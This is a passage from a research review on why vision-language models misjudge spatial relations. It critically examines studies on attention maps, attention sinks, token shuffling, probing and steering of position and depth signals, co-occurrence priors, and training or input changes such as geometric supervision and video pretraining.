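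*Explainability for Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, predicts that the debate will not end soon and warns that changing attention weights without retraining can bias a test. ScalingVis and experiments that turn heads off both make such changes, so the rest of the model has to work with attention it was not trained on. The warning applies more to drops in performance than to gains, because disrupting a model can easily make it worse. An improvement like LLaVA-1.6's on the furniture photographs needs another explanation, such as better-placed attention or a change in default answers.

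An attention weight alone is a poor measure of a token's influence, because the token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. An image patch with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.05. Another patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector four times as long, although it would look much fainter on an attention map.

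In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some background patches in LLaVA-1.5 get high attention regardless of which word the model is processing. They call these patches visual attention sinks. The sinks' vectors have extremely large values in the same few positions as the vector of the start-of-text token, which also gets a lot of attention but carries little meaning. Blocking the text tokens' attention to the sinks hardly affected performance, whereas blocking their attention to an equal number of random patches reduced it significantly.

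High attention to an irrelevant part of the image is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The sinks lie mostly in the background, so they may not explain the cases where LLaVA-1.5 attended to an irrelevant object, but an attention map alone can't distinguish a harmless sink from a distraction. The finding that 90% of the attention goes to text is also harder to interpret, because some of that attention falls on the start-of-text token, a sink that has little influence on the answer.

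In heads that seemed to focus on image content, Kang and colleagues then redistributed 60% of the attention on sinks among the other visual tokens. On CV-Bench, which includes questions about spatial relations and depth, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.6% on the 2D questions and from 58.4% to 59.0% on the 3D questions. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 0.1 points on each. When they redistributed attention in every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero. Attention that looks wasted may therefore be necessary in some heads, and moving it to the rest of the image in the image-focused heads does little for spatial questions.

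### Right region, wrong answer

Misplaced attention does not seem to cause most errors. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models on questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. The models' deeper layers gave the marked region more attention per patch than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly.

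Liu and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence in the image but fail to use it. Attention to a region doesn't prove that the model perceived its contents correctly, since a model can attend to a line of small print and misread it. Most of the research evidence also comes from questions about documents, receipts and signs, where the answer is in one place. A question about whether a cup is on a table requires comparing two places, and a model could attend to both and still get the comparison wrong.

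They also used attention to improve the answers. They identified the layers that best locate the marked regions, darkened the parts of the image that get little attention in those layers, and asked the question again. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points across eight models, with the largest gain, 11.1 points, for a LLaVA model. For technical reasons, the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to darken the images for the LLaVA and InternVL models. The gains for those models show that Qwen's attention can locate useful evidence, but not that LLaVA or InternVL had already found it.

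Vo and colleagues, who found that models often gave the familiar answer for altered animals and logos, report a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model attended to the relevant details of flags, car logos, patterned grids and three-legged animals, but often counted them wrong. They also found that the true number of legs can be recovered from an encoder's output. They regard both findings as strong evidence that memorized knowledge overrides what the model sees.

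The attention maps are the weaker part of that case. Any model asked to count legs should attend to the legs, whether it counts them or just recognizes a dog. Vo and colleagues also used the last layer's attention from the answer token, for example the "3" in the model's output. If they measured it at the position of the "3" itself, the map shows what the model attended to after choosing the number, because the model chooses it at the preceding token.

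According to Ge and colleagues, *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) also found that models can attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly. That study concerned small visual details, so the errors could just as easily come from poor resolution as from a strong expectation.

### Right answers without the object's patches

The opposite can also happen. In an experiment on 614 What'sUp photographs, *Grounding Isn't Knowing* replaced all the visual tokens covering an object with an average token that carried no information about the picture.

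| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Box around the object correct | Relation correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Object's tokens replaced | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Surrounding tokens replaced too | 2.6% | 89.7% |

The box scores are averages over three levels of strictness. Replacing the object's tokens made precise boxes nearly impossible but hardly affected the answers about relations. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the model may get the object's approximate position from other patches. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found ordering information in background tokens.

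But a block of identical average tokens may reveal where the object was, just as a blacked-out silhouette can in a photograph. Consistent with this, the model became much worse at naming relations when the researchers stopped the text tokens from attending to the object's tokens in every layer. Unlike replacing the tokens, blocking attention also hides the gap where the object was.

Low overlap between a model's attention and an object's box doesn't prove that the model lacks information about the object's position. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B can't confirm this, because the model was right only 24.8% of the time with the original tokens, about the same as guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues had reported 60–73% for LLaVA-1.5 on the same benchmark. The newer study's figure was lower even though it left out "on" and "under", the relations on which the model had done worst. Differences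 in the prompts may explain the gap, and they make it risky to generalize from one study of how this model attends to images.

### Whether co-occurrence misdirects the attention

Attention maps show that wrong answers often coincide with misplaced attention, at least in LLaVA-1.5, and the interventions show that changing the attention can change the answers. Neither finding explains why the attention is misplaced, though the popular explanation is co-occurrence.

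Chen and colleagues searched LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples for phrases such as "to the left of" and "beneath the", and found that "left" and "right" were more common than other relations. The model was also most confident and accurate on these two relations. This could mean that practice with a relation helps a model learn where to attend. But "left" and "right" may also be easier because objects side by side hide less of each other.

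The counts also measure only how often a relation appears in the text, whatever the objects, whereas the explanation is about which objects appear together. A model that had seen too few examples of "under" would make mistakes even with objects it had never seen together. *Seeing but Not Believing* likewise only suggests co-occurrence as an explanation, saying that a model wrongly connected the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver" probably because the two often appear together in training text.

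Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, ran a more direct test with photographs of construction sites. Zhou edited them to make 355 pairs showing the same worker near an excavator and far from it, plus versions with no worker. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B had to say whether the worker was close enough to be in danger. When the worker was far away, Qwen wrongly reported a hazard in 74% of the pictures and InternVL in 100%. When there was no worker, Qwen reported a hazard in only 11%.

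Zhou compared how much each change to the picture raised a model's hazard score $m$, which is its score for "hazard" minus its score for "safe":

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average of } (m_{\text{far}} - m_{\text{no worker}})}{\text{average of } (m_{\text{near}} - m_{\text{far}})}$$

The ratio was 2.4 for Qwen and 3.2 for InternVL, so adding a distant worker mattered much more than moving the worker next to the machine. Both models still responded to distance, with Qwen giving the nearer worker the higher score in 79% of pairs and InternVL in 73%.

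If misdirected attention caused these false alarms, changing the responsible heads should have reduced them. Zhou found that intervening on attention heads or individual neurons did not eliminate the bias. This counts against the idea that a few misdirected heads cause it, although such a test could miss a cause spread over many heads.

It is also uncertain whether the bias comes from co-occurrence in the training data. A struck-by hazard requires a worker, so adding one should raise the score. InternVL reported a hazard in every picture that contained a worker, near or far, which could reflect a general tendency to warn about workers around heavy machinery. Zhou did not measure how often workers and excavators appear together in either model's training data. A decisive experiment would train otherwise identical models on pictures in which the same objects appear together equally often but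 in different arrangements, then compare where the models attend and what they answer.

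## Whether spatial information is missing, lost or unused inside the model

Attention maps show where a model gathers information, but not what information it gets or whether its answer depends on that information. When a model says that a cup is on the table but the picture shows it underneath, there are three possible explanations besides co-occurrence. The cup's position may be missing because the vision encoder never captured it. It may be lost between the encoder and the language model. Or it may be unused because the language model has the position but answers from something else.

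### What each explanation predicts

The strongest argument that spatial information is missing from the encoder's output is based on how CLIP is trained. Captions seldom mention positions, so an encoder can discard positional information and still match images to captions almost perfectly. No language model can then recover that information.

Spatial information may be lost because the language model was trained on text before it received any images. It must then process hundreds of visual tokens, which arrive as a single sequence and differ greatly from word vectors, and LLaVA's short training may not be enough to adapt it.

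Spatial information could go unused because a model doesn't necessarily rely on all the information it has. A cup's position, for example, may be present in the model's activations while other signals, such as expectations about cups, have more influence on the answer.

| Explanation | Probe on the encoder's output | Probe inside the language model | What should correct the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
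| Missing | Fails | Fails | A better encoder |
| Lost | Succeeds | Fails | Clearer position signals |
| Unused | Succeeds | Succeeds, even when the answer is wrong | Strengthening the signal already there |

Errors could lean towards the usual arrangement whether spatial information is missing, lost or unused. The table relies on probes, which researchers train on labeled examples, so a probe may learn to work out a position that the model never worked out. Only a causal intervention can show that the information affects the answer.

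### Shuffled tokens and oversized vectors

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, make the most detailed case that spatial information is lost inside the model. They randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens before passing them to the language model. Accuracy did not fall sharply, though it should have if the model located objects by the order of the tokens.

| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled |
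|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| GQA (general questions, some about relations) | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| CV-Bench 2D (includes spatial relations) | 56.6% | 56.3% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats an image as a "bag of tokens". However, shuffling the tokens removes only the language model's numbering of them. The encoder adds its own position signals before the tokens reach the language model, so the vector for a patch of the cup may still contain the cup's position after shuffling.

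The benchmarks are also undemanding. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with all 576 visual tokens averaged into one, its scores on three of these benchmarks fell by at most 8.5%. They acknowledge that the benchmarks may not test detailed spatial reasoning.

They blame the length, or norm, of the visual tokens. The vectors that leave LLaVA's projector are roughly 10 to 1,000 units long, while word vectors are at most about 1 unit long. LLaVA's language model marks position by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's place in the line. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is then

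$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|\cos\phi}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the rotated vectors and $d$ is their number of dimensions. On this account, long visual tokens would produce enormous scores and crowd out the text, so the model learns to scale them down. The image then gets little attention, and the position signal, which works only through attention, has little effect. Qi and colleagues call this embedding norm suppression.

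A weak point in the derivation is that the length multiplies the whole score, so it amplifies differences in position as much as differences in content. The language model also rescales every vector before computing its queries and keys, so a long visual token doesn't directly produce a large score. Length could still matter because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and the same addition changes a long vector proportionally less.

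To test the proposed remedy, the researchers trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5. Both used visual tokens rescaled to the length of word vectors, and one also received features from earlier layers of the encoder. The researchers tested both versions on 3,000 questions about colored shapes, such as "What color is at the bottom of the image?"

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Rescaled tokens | Rescaled tokens and earlier features |
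|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes: position in the image | 76.3% | 79.6% | 83.4% |
| Shapes: position relative to another shape | 36.9% | 39.0% | 46.2% |
| Shapes: all questions | 56.6% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Rescaling alone added about 3 points on each test, so norm suppression explains at most a small part of the errors. Features from the encoder's earlier layers added twice as much on the shapes test. This gain suggests that the encoder's final layers drop spatial detail that its earlier layers still contain, which fits "missing" at least as well as "lost".

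Rescaling spread attention more evenly over the image, while adding the earlier features concentrated it, yet both versions were more accurate than the original. How tightly a model focuses its attention is therefore a poor guide to how well it locates things.

### Changing the encoder and the position code

If flattening the image into a line destroys its layout, giving each visual token a row and a column should help. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* tested this in versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with four different encoders. CLIP and its later relatives SigLIP and SigLIP2 learned by matching images to captions, while AIMv2 learned with a generative objective. The researchers trained each version on the same data, with and without these two-dimensional positions.

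| Encoder | CV-Bench 2D: line | CV-Bench 2D: rows and columns | VSR: line | VSR: rows and columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% | 44.3% | 55.8% | 57.2% |
| SigLIP | 41.2% | 42.5% | 54.9% | 57.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 44.2% | 41.5% | 52.7% | 56.5% |
| AIMv2 | 46.6% | 43.2% | 56.2% | 60.3% |

The two-dimensional code raised accuracy on VSR with all four encoders. It lowered accuracy on CV-Bench 2D with three of them and on both counting benchmarks with all four. The paper concludes that the choice of encoder matters more. It credits AIMv2 with the best score on CV-Bench 2D, but its table shows CLIP ahead.

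Other features of the experiment make it hard to interpret. Guessing would score about 50% on VSR, so none of these models was good at the task. The CLIP version also scored only 33% on GQA, compared with 61% for Qi and colleagues' copy of the same model. Smaller images (256 pixels wide instead of 336) may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests a more general problem. The language model had also learned to use one-dimensional positions from a huge amount of text, so LLaVA's training may have been too short for it to learn a new way of encoding position.

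These results give little support to flattening as the main cause of spatial errors, though longer training with two-dimensional positions could give a different result. Qwen2.5-VL, which had much more training and differs in many other ways, scored 75% on CV-Bench 2D and 89% on VSR.

### Layout spread across the background

Many encoders retain at least some spatial information. *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier studies recovered depth, surface orientation and matching points between views from encoder features, and that one method reads coarse depth from CLIP without training a probe. It also notes that these studies don't establish whether a language model can use the information.

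*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* addresses that question with causal interventions on five models: two versions of Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral-12B. The simplest pictures show three colored squares in a row or column, and the model must name the color of the square on a given side of another. Probes trained on the objects' visual tokens identified each object's place in the row almost perfectly.

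The researchers then applied the same probes to the background and found that the empty patches above and below the left-hand square also carried the signal for "left". To test whether these background strips affect the answer, they swapped visual tokens between the left and right sides while keeping the colors the same. Swapping only the tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change the answer. When they also swapped the background strips, the model named the square on the opposite side.

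When the researchers removed the position signal from the visual tokens, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the one in three expected from guessing. In this condition, swapping the squares' tokens in the middle layers did change the answer, so the language model had computed its own ordering of the squares as a backup.

These interventions used questions that the models answered correctly. To study errors, the researchers used photographs from COCO-spatial and added the probes' position directions to every visual token. As a control, they added random directions instead.

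| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without intervention | 53% | 60% |
| Accuracy with random directions | 57% | 65% |
| Accuracy with position directions | 72% | 82% |
| Errors corrected by position directions | 40% | 55% |

The method adds the same vectors to every token, so they contain no information about where anything is in a given picture. If they help the model answer correctly, the position was probably already there but had too little influence on the answer, which supports "unused", or at least "underused". On the original What'sUp photographs, the method also corrected 53–68% of errors on relations such as "on" and "under".

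The figures in the table overstate the effect because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention separately for each question, although gains remained when they chose it on different questions. Vectors learned from horizontal arrangements also corrected 33% of vertical errors, compared with 35% for vectors learned from vertical arrangements. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a shared code for order, but it could also mean that the vectors work partly by changing the model's bias toward particular answers.

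The strips also weaken the idea that a model's attention is misplaced when it falls outside an object's box, because a patch of bare tabletop may encode the mug's position. They don't refute it for LLaVA-1.5, which was not among the five models.

### Positions attached to words

The object's position still has to get from the visual tokens to the answer. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced it by running a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then transferring activations from the mirror-image run to the original. Transferring the visual tokens' activations changed the model's belief about left and right only in early layers, and transferring the text's activations changed it only in later layers. In a narrow band of middle layers, transferring just the activations of the word for the object, such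 as "dog", was enough to change it.

This suggests that the model attaches a location to the object's word and then reasons with the word. To isolate the location, the researchers placed images of objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid. They took the activation $\phi$ of the object's word for each cell and subtracted the object's average over all the cells, $\bar{\phi}$. Averaging the result over $N$ objects gives what they call a spatial ID:

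$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi(o,i,j) - \bar{\phi}(o)\right]$$

For a cup in the top left cell, the subtraction removes what the vectors for "cup" share across all positions. Averaging over objects then removes anything still specific to cups, which leaves a vector for "top left".

If models use these vectors, changing them should change the answers. Across 11 models, subtracting the ID for an object's side and adding the ID for the opposite side reversed a median of about 64% of left–right and similar judgments. Random vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%. The IDs clearly have more effect than noise, but the high rate for random vectors shows how disruptive the method is. The researchers scaled the added vectors to five times the length of the activation they were changing.

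Kang and colleagues also used spatial IDs to look for the source of errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. When these models answered incorrectly, the IDs on the object words tended to be wrong too. The models were therefore answering in line with the wrong positions they had, which favors "missing" or "lost" over "unused" for these two models.

To choose between those two, the researchers blurred either the object or other parts of the photograph. LLaVA's wrong answers depended more on other parts of the photograph than its right answers did. The researchers attribute this to the encoder failing to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they place its failure after the encoder, where visual information passes to the words. They describe both diagnoses as preliminary. A wrong ID might also result from expectation, if the model attaches a usual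 position to "cup" before using the picture.

In LLaVA-1.5, height and depth shared a direction. IDs that moved the answer between "above" and "below" also moved it between "in front" and "behind". This could help explain why some models in Min and colleagues' tests judged distance by height in the picture.

### When a position changes the answer

A position attached to a word may have no effect until later in the model. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) asked ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters which quarter of a picture contained an object. They then changed the activation $h$ of the object's word at one layer:

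$$h \leftarrow h + 5\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}})$$

Here $C_{\text{source}}$ is the average activation for objects in the correct quarter and $C_{\text{target}}$ is the average for a different quarter. Success is how much more often the model chooses the target quarter than it does after a random change of the same length.

Making the change in the first layers had almost no effect. When the models had to answer with a letter alone, the effect peaked at 8 to 33 percentage points, in the middle layers of the smaller models and later in the larger ones. Even the strongest effect left most answers unchanged, so these directions are only part of what determines an answer.

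The effect depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It fell to nearly zero in eight of the ten models when the prompt said "Let's think step by step", but was positive in all ten, from 2 to 40 points, when the prompt told the models to describe where they saw the object. Wang and Xu conclude that abstract step-by-step reasoning suppresses the immediate route from the word for the object to the answer.

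They measured the immediate effect from the probabilities of the answer letters before the model had written anything, when a model that is about to reason would not normally give a letter. In three models they also measured the effect just before the answer that followed the reasoning, where the change did favor the target quarter. When models wrote out full responses, steering towards wrong quarters cut accuracy by 8 to 21 points in nine of the ten models under the letter-only prompt. Under step-by-step prompting, it still cut accuracy by 13 to 16 points in models that had coped well with that prompt. The position evidently kept influencing the final answer, perhaps through what the model wrote.

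The same model may use an encoded position under one prompt and give it less weight under another, so a single failure doesn't show that the model can't use positions from the picture in its answers.

### Depth that a probe can recover

The clearest examples of unused information concern depth. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B which of two objects was closer in computer-generated scenes where the objects' height in the picture suggested the wrong answer. The model was right 42.8% of the time, while a probe applied to the difference between the two objects' visual tokens was right 99.0% of the time.

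The researchers trained the probe on scenes where neither height nor size predicted depth, so it was not simply relying on those cues. It also depended on the picture, since replacing photographs in which height was misleading with a gray image cut its accuracy from 82.6% to 40.3%.

They then strengthened the signal for each pair by adding the probe's depth direction to the tokens of the object the probe judged closer and subtracting it from the other object's tokens.

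| Accuracy when height misleads | Computer-generated: before | After | Photographs: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0% | 84.4% | 69.4% | 77.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4% | 47.0% | 46.5% | 61.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2% | 32.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0% | 37.6% | 39.6% | 38.2% |

For the Qwen and LLaVA models, this is good evidence that the activations contained enough information for a better answer. It is weaker evidence that the models had computed the depth themselves. The probe learned its direction from labeled depth orders, so the intervention partly supplies the model with a trained classifier's output in a form that affects its answer. Even this intervention had little effect on Gemma and the larger InternVL model.

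In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) found that a probe could read objects' positions on the ground from the language model's activations in Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B about as well as from exact measurements of the picture. The models may therefore have stored only where things appear in the image, with the probe calculating the ground layout. When the models drew a map of the scene from above, they compressed its depth, relative to its width, to 25–31% of the correct value.

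Newer closed models also have trouble working out the layout from a picture. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, were right on 76–86% of statements about arrangements of simple shapes. Their accuracy was 18 to 37 points lower when a cue such as width in pixels was misleading. When given the shapes' ground coordinates and a precise definition of each relation, they were right at least 99% of the time. Dan therefore infers that the failure occurs before the models reason about relations. Without access to the models' activations, outsiders cannot tell whether the layout is missing, lost or unused.

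A related proposal is that models have a map of the scene, but information about color and shape obscures it. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B using videos of colored shapes in random layouts. Probes recovered what the objects looked like far better than where they were. They then averaged each object's activations over many layouts, which leaves mainly its color and shape, and removed that component. The remaining activations resembled the physical layout, most clearly in the middle layers.

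Their evidence that color misleads the models is weaker. Shuffling the objects' colors changed 41.0% of answers about the order of distances, nearly as many as scrambling their positions did (48.6%). But objects in these scenes are identified only by color and shape. Unless the question is updated to match the new colors, "the red cube" may refer to an object in a different place, and the correct answer may change.

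Similarly, pushing an object's activation along one of the map's axes moved the position that a probe read from that activation, but this doesn't show that the model's answer changed. The researchers also fine-tuned the models for 500 steps with an extra term that keeps nearby objects close together in the activations. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised Qwen's accuracy on the easiest questions about relative direction by 12.1 points. Its overall gain on the same benchmark is 6.3 points in one of the paper's tables and 4.3 in another. Better maps apparently lead to better answers, but training can create a map that the model didn't have before, as well as uncover an existing one.

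### Whether expectations displace what the model has encoded

In pattern completion, the model would encode the cup's position but still answer with the usual arrangement. Other cues may also override an encoded position. In Zou and Marttinen's scenes, the overriding cue was height or size in the picture, which is unrelated to which objects go together. Showing that an expectation overrode the evidence therefore requires a test in which the two conflict.

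Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, ran such a test on ten models with pictures of things in the wrong color, such as a blue banana. Individual models favored the pictured color over the usual one in 58–96% of cases. Probes could recover the pictured color from early layers almost equally well whether the model favored "blue" or "yellow", so weak encoding did not explain why models failed in some cases and succeeded in others.

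The final scores for "blue" and "yellow" determine the model's answer, so the difference between them is almost guaranteed to correlate strongly with which answer wins. The paper's main comparison therefore adds less than it seems to. It found that this difference predicted the answer (a correlation of 0.847), while the strength of the encoding did not (0.198). When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues strengthened the visual signal in early layers, accuracy improved by at most 3.8%, and in some setups it fell.

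Color is also easier than position, because a patch of a blue banana is blue whatever surrounds it, while judging "under" requires the model to relate two objects. The researchers also asked about relative size but treated those results with caution, because changing "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?" gave inconsistent results.

Other evidence suggests that models usually rely on the picture over prior knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what color a strawberry *usually* is. The models gave the usual color only 18–56% of the time, mostly because they reported the color in the picture instead. When a model answered "red", the answer depended on 2.5–4.8% of its attention heads. Turning those heads off switched 68–96% of such answers to the color in the picture. When the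 question was about the strawberry shown, turning them off changed at most 7.5% of answers.

If spatial relations work the same way, the usual arrangement could override the picture only after a few heads brought it in. Zhou tried to remove the false alarms about construction workers by intervening on heads and failed, which suggests that spatial relations may work differently. Lietzow and colleagues also analyzed only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. This excludes every case in which a model was asked about the blue strawberry in front of it and called it "red", which is the kind of error the popular explanation is meant to explain.

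## What changes when models get different data, training or input

Changing a model's training or input can test the causes of its errors more directly than observing the unchanged model. If models give the wrong location for a cup because they learned mainly which things go together, then training with data or objectives that reward correct geometry should remove the errors, even on new scenes, while making the model larger without such a change should not.

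A higher score alone doesn't confirm this, because spatial training could also help a model that simply has poor vision. Even a gain confined to unusual pictures could come from better vision, with no change in the prior. The model in the Bayesian example has a 95% prior for "on" and visual evidence that favors the right answer by a factor of 10, so it always answers "on". If better vision raises that factor to 100, the model will answer "under" whenever the cup is under the table, and it will still answer "on" whenever the cup is on the table.

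Testing neutral objects in the same positions would help separate the two causes, but studies of training and input rarely do this. Most measure spatial skill and provide little evidence about expectations.

### Learning from video instead of captions

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns from video without any captions. During training, part of each clip is hidden, and the model predicts the vectors that describe the hidden part instead of its pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give a loss that amounts to

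$$\left\| \, p\big(f(V_{\text{visible}})\big) - \bar{f}(V_{\text{hidden}}) \, \right\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $\bar{f}$ is a slowly updated copy of it, $p$ is the network that makes the prediction, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences.

One test of V-JEPA uses pairs of videos that are the same except that one contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model predicts the next frames, and its "surprise" is the distance between the prediction and what the video shows. The model's answer counts as correct if its surprise is higher for the impossible video. Both videos contain the same objects, so learning which objects usually appear together doesn't help the model tell them apart.

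V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Two multimodal language models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks, which perform close to chance.

The contrast is weaker evidence for blaming the training objective than it appears, because the two kinds of model took different tests. Garrido and colleagues measured V-JEPA's surprise directly, while the language models were asked to identify the impossible video. A language model might register the violation internally and still give the wrong answer.

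Learning from video without captions is also not enough. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, did little better than an untrained network on the same surprise test as V-JEPA. Garrido and colleagues therefore attribute V-JEPA's better results to predicting learned vectors, although the two models also had different training data. Scale mattered less. A version of V-JEPA with only 115 million parameters scored over 85% on IntPhys, and a version trained on 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70% on every property tested.

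One version of V-JEPA scored 98% on GRASP's videos about support, the property closest to a cup resting on a table, compared with 58% for untrained networks. But it was not reliably better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

Unlike most spatial tests, this one rewards strong expectations, because a model that didn't expect the ball to reappear couldn't detect that it was missing. V-JEPA shows that training can produce both an expectation about a scene and a signal when the scene violates it. But V-JEPA doesn't answer questions, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained this way would report that the cup is under the table or describe the usual arrangement instead.

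### Adding geometry to a language model's training

*S-Mind* (2026) keeps the language model and adds tokens intended to represent a scene's three-dimensional structure. Training these tokens only on the text objective changed accuracy by at most 1.24 points, so the extra tokens and computation did little by themselves. Training them to match the scene's geometry helped much more.

| | Without geometry supervision | With geometry supervision |
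|---|---|---|
| MindCube-Tiny, all questions | 74.0% | 81.8% |
| MindCube-Tiny, questions about two views | 56.6% | 94.9% |
| BLINK, all questions | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| BLINK, questions about several views | 40.6% | 52.6% |

The MindCube gain came entirely from the 274 questions that relate two views. The model got about 105 more of these right but only about 82 more across all 1,050 questions, so it did slightly worse on the rest.

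*S-Mind* also supports the premise about training objectives more directly. The model had learned some geometry in an earlier stage of training. After fine-tuning without a geometric loss, the researchers could recover 49% of 3D points from its tokens, compared with 76% after fine-tuning with a small geometric loss. Text-based training can therefore erode spatial information that a model already has. Giving the geometric loss ten times as much weight preserved no more of this information and lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 64.0%.

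Other changes to training have had smaller or narrower effects. Rescaling LLaVA's visual tokens added about 3 points, and rewarding consistent, accurate reasoning added 2. SpatiaLab's fine-tuning did improve scores on other benchmarks by 5 to 12 points, but fine-tuning CLIP on edited photographs barely reduced its dependence on familiar combinations in generated images.

Spatial training also doesn't guarantee that answers follow the picture. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) asked models about distances in scenes shown from several viewpoints. Leading models, including some built for spatial tasks, often gave the same wrong answer from every viewpoint. ZoeDepth, which only estimates depth, responded more to the changing views and made smaller errors. The repeated wrong answers could come from an expectation about typical distances or from misreading every view in the same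 way.

Contrast pairs can also serve as training data. *STAR* (2026) used an image generator to edit the decisive region of a picture so that a different answer became correct, then used GPT-6 Astra to check that the rest had stayed the same. The resulting 6,176 pairs reward grounded checking far more directly than captions do.

### Finding the view that contradicts the others

In *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning nearly doubled the accuracy of a model much smaller than the best performer. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with four views of a computer-generated room. Three views show the same scene, and the model has to find the fourth, which shows it after one edit. Every view looks plausible by itself, so the model can't find the answer from expectations about rooms and has to use spatial skill.

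| Edit | GPT-6 Astra Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 92% | 97% |
| An object's identity or appearance changed | 83% | 97% |
| Room mirrored | 64% | 95% |
| Object deleted | 61% | 98% |
| Object moved | 27% | 72% |
| Object rotated | 7% | 76% |
| All questions | 39.7% | 83.3% |

GPT-6 Astra Pro was the best of the six models tested, and the other five scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Astra Pro's 7% on rotated objects is so far below chance that something must have led it to choose the wrong views. Many questions include an unchanged view that looks different because furniture hides an object or the camera angle is unusual. In an earlier study with 100 questions, replacing that view with a clear frontal one raised Astra Pro's accuracy on moved objects from below 30% to above 60%. The clear view also gave the model a better reference, which could explain some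 of the gain, but the models' errors had been concentrated on the misleading views. The models seem to mistake a difference in how a view looks for a difference in layout, an error unrelated to which objects go together.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 about other rooms. Its accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% after training on the answers alone, and to 41.8% when the training data also included explanations of what had changed and which views showed it. They kept the vision encoder frozen, so its output must already have contained enough information for some of the additional correct answers.

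The trained model may have learned some general spatial skill, but it probably also learned how the benchmark works. It scored 58% on rotated objects, where the far stronger Astra Pro had scored 7% on the full set. Learning to discount the misleading views would improve its score a lot even if it judged orientation no better. The order of the images also affected its answers, whereas a model that had identified the edited view would choose it in any position. Its accuracy averaged 38.9% over four orders, but it answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four.

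The test rooms were new, but they came from the same seven sources and had the same six kinds of edit, so the improvement might not carry over to other spatial tests.

### Supplying the missing geometry

The models that Dan tested made almost no errors once they had coordinates and precise definitions. Cao and colleagues also supplied geometry when they tested GPT-6 Astra Pro on 100 questions. The model scored 40% with instructions on how to compare the views, and 61% when the prompt also gave each camera's exact position and direction. Its accuracy on moved objects rose from 4 of 20 to 14 of 20.

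They also report a baseline of 24% without instructions, which may make the instructions look more effective than they are. They chose the 100 questions partly based on Astra Pro's first answers, then reused those answers as the baseline. Astra Pro might have scored higher on a second attempt even with the same prompt.

A second camera can supply depth without anyone measuring it. Two cameras side by side see the same object at slightly different horizontal positions, and the difference, called disparity, depends on distance:

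$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

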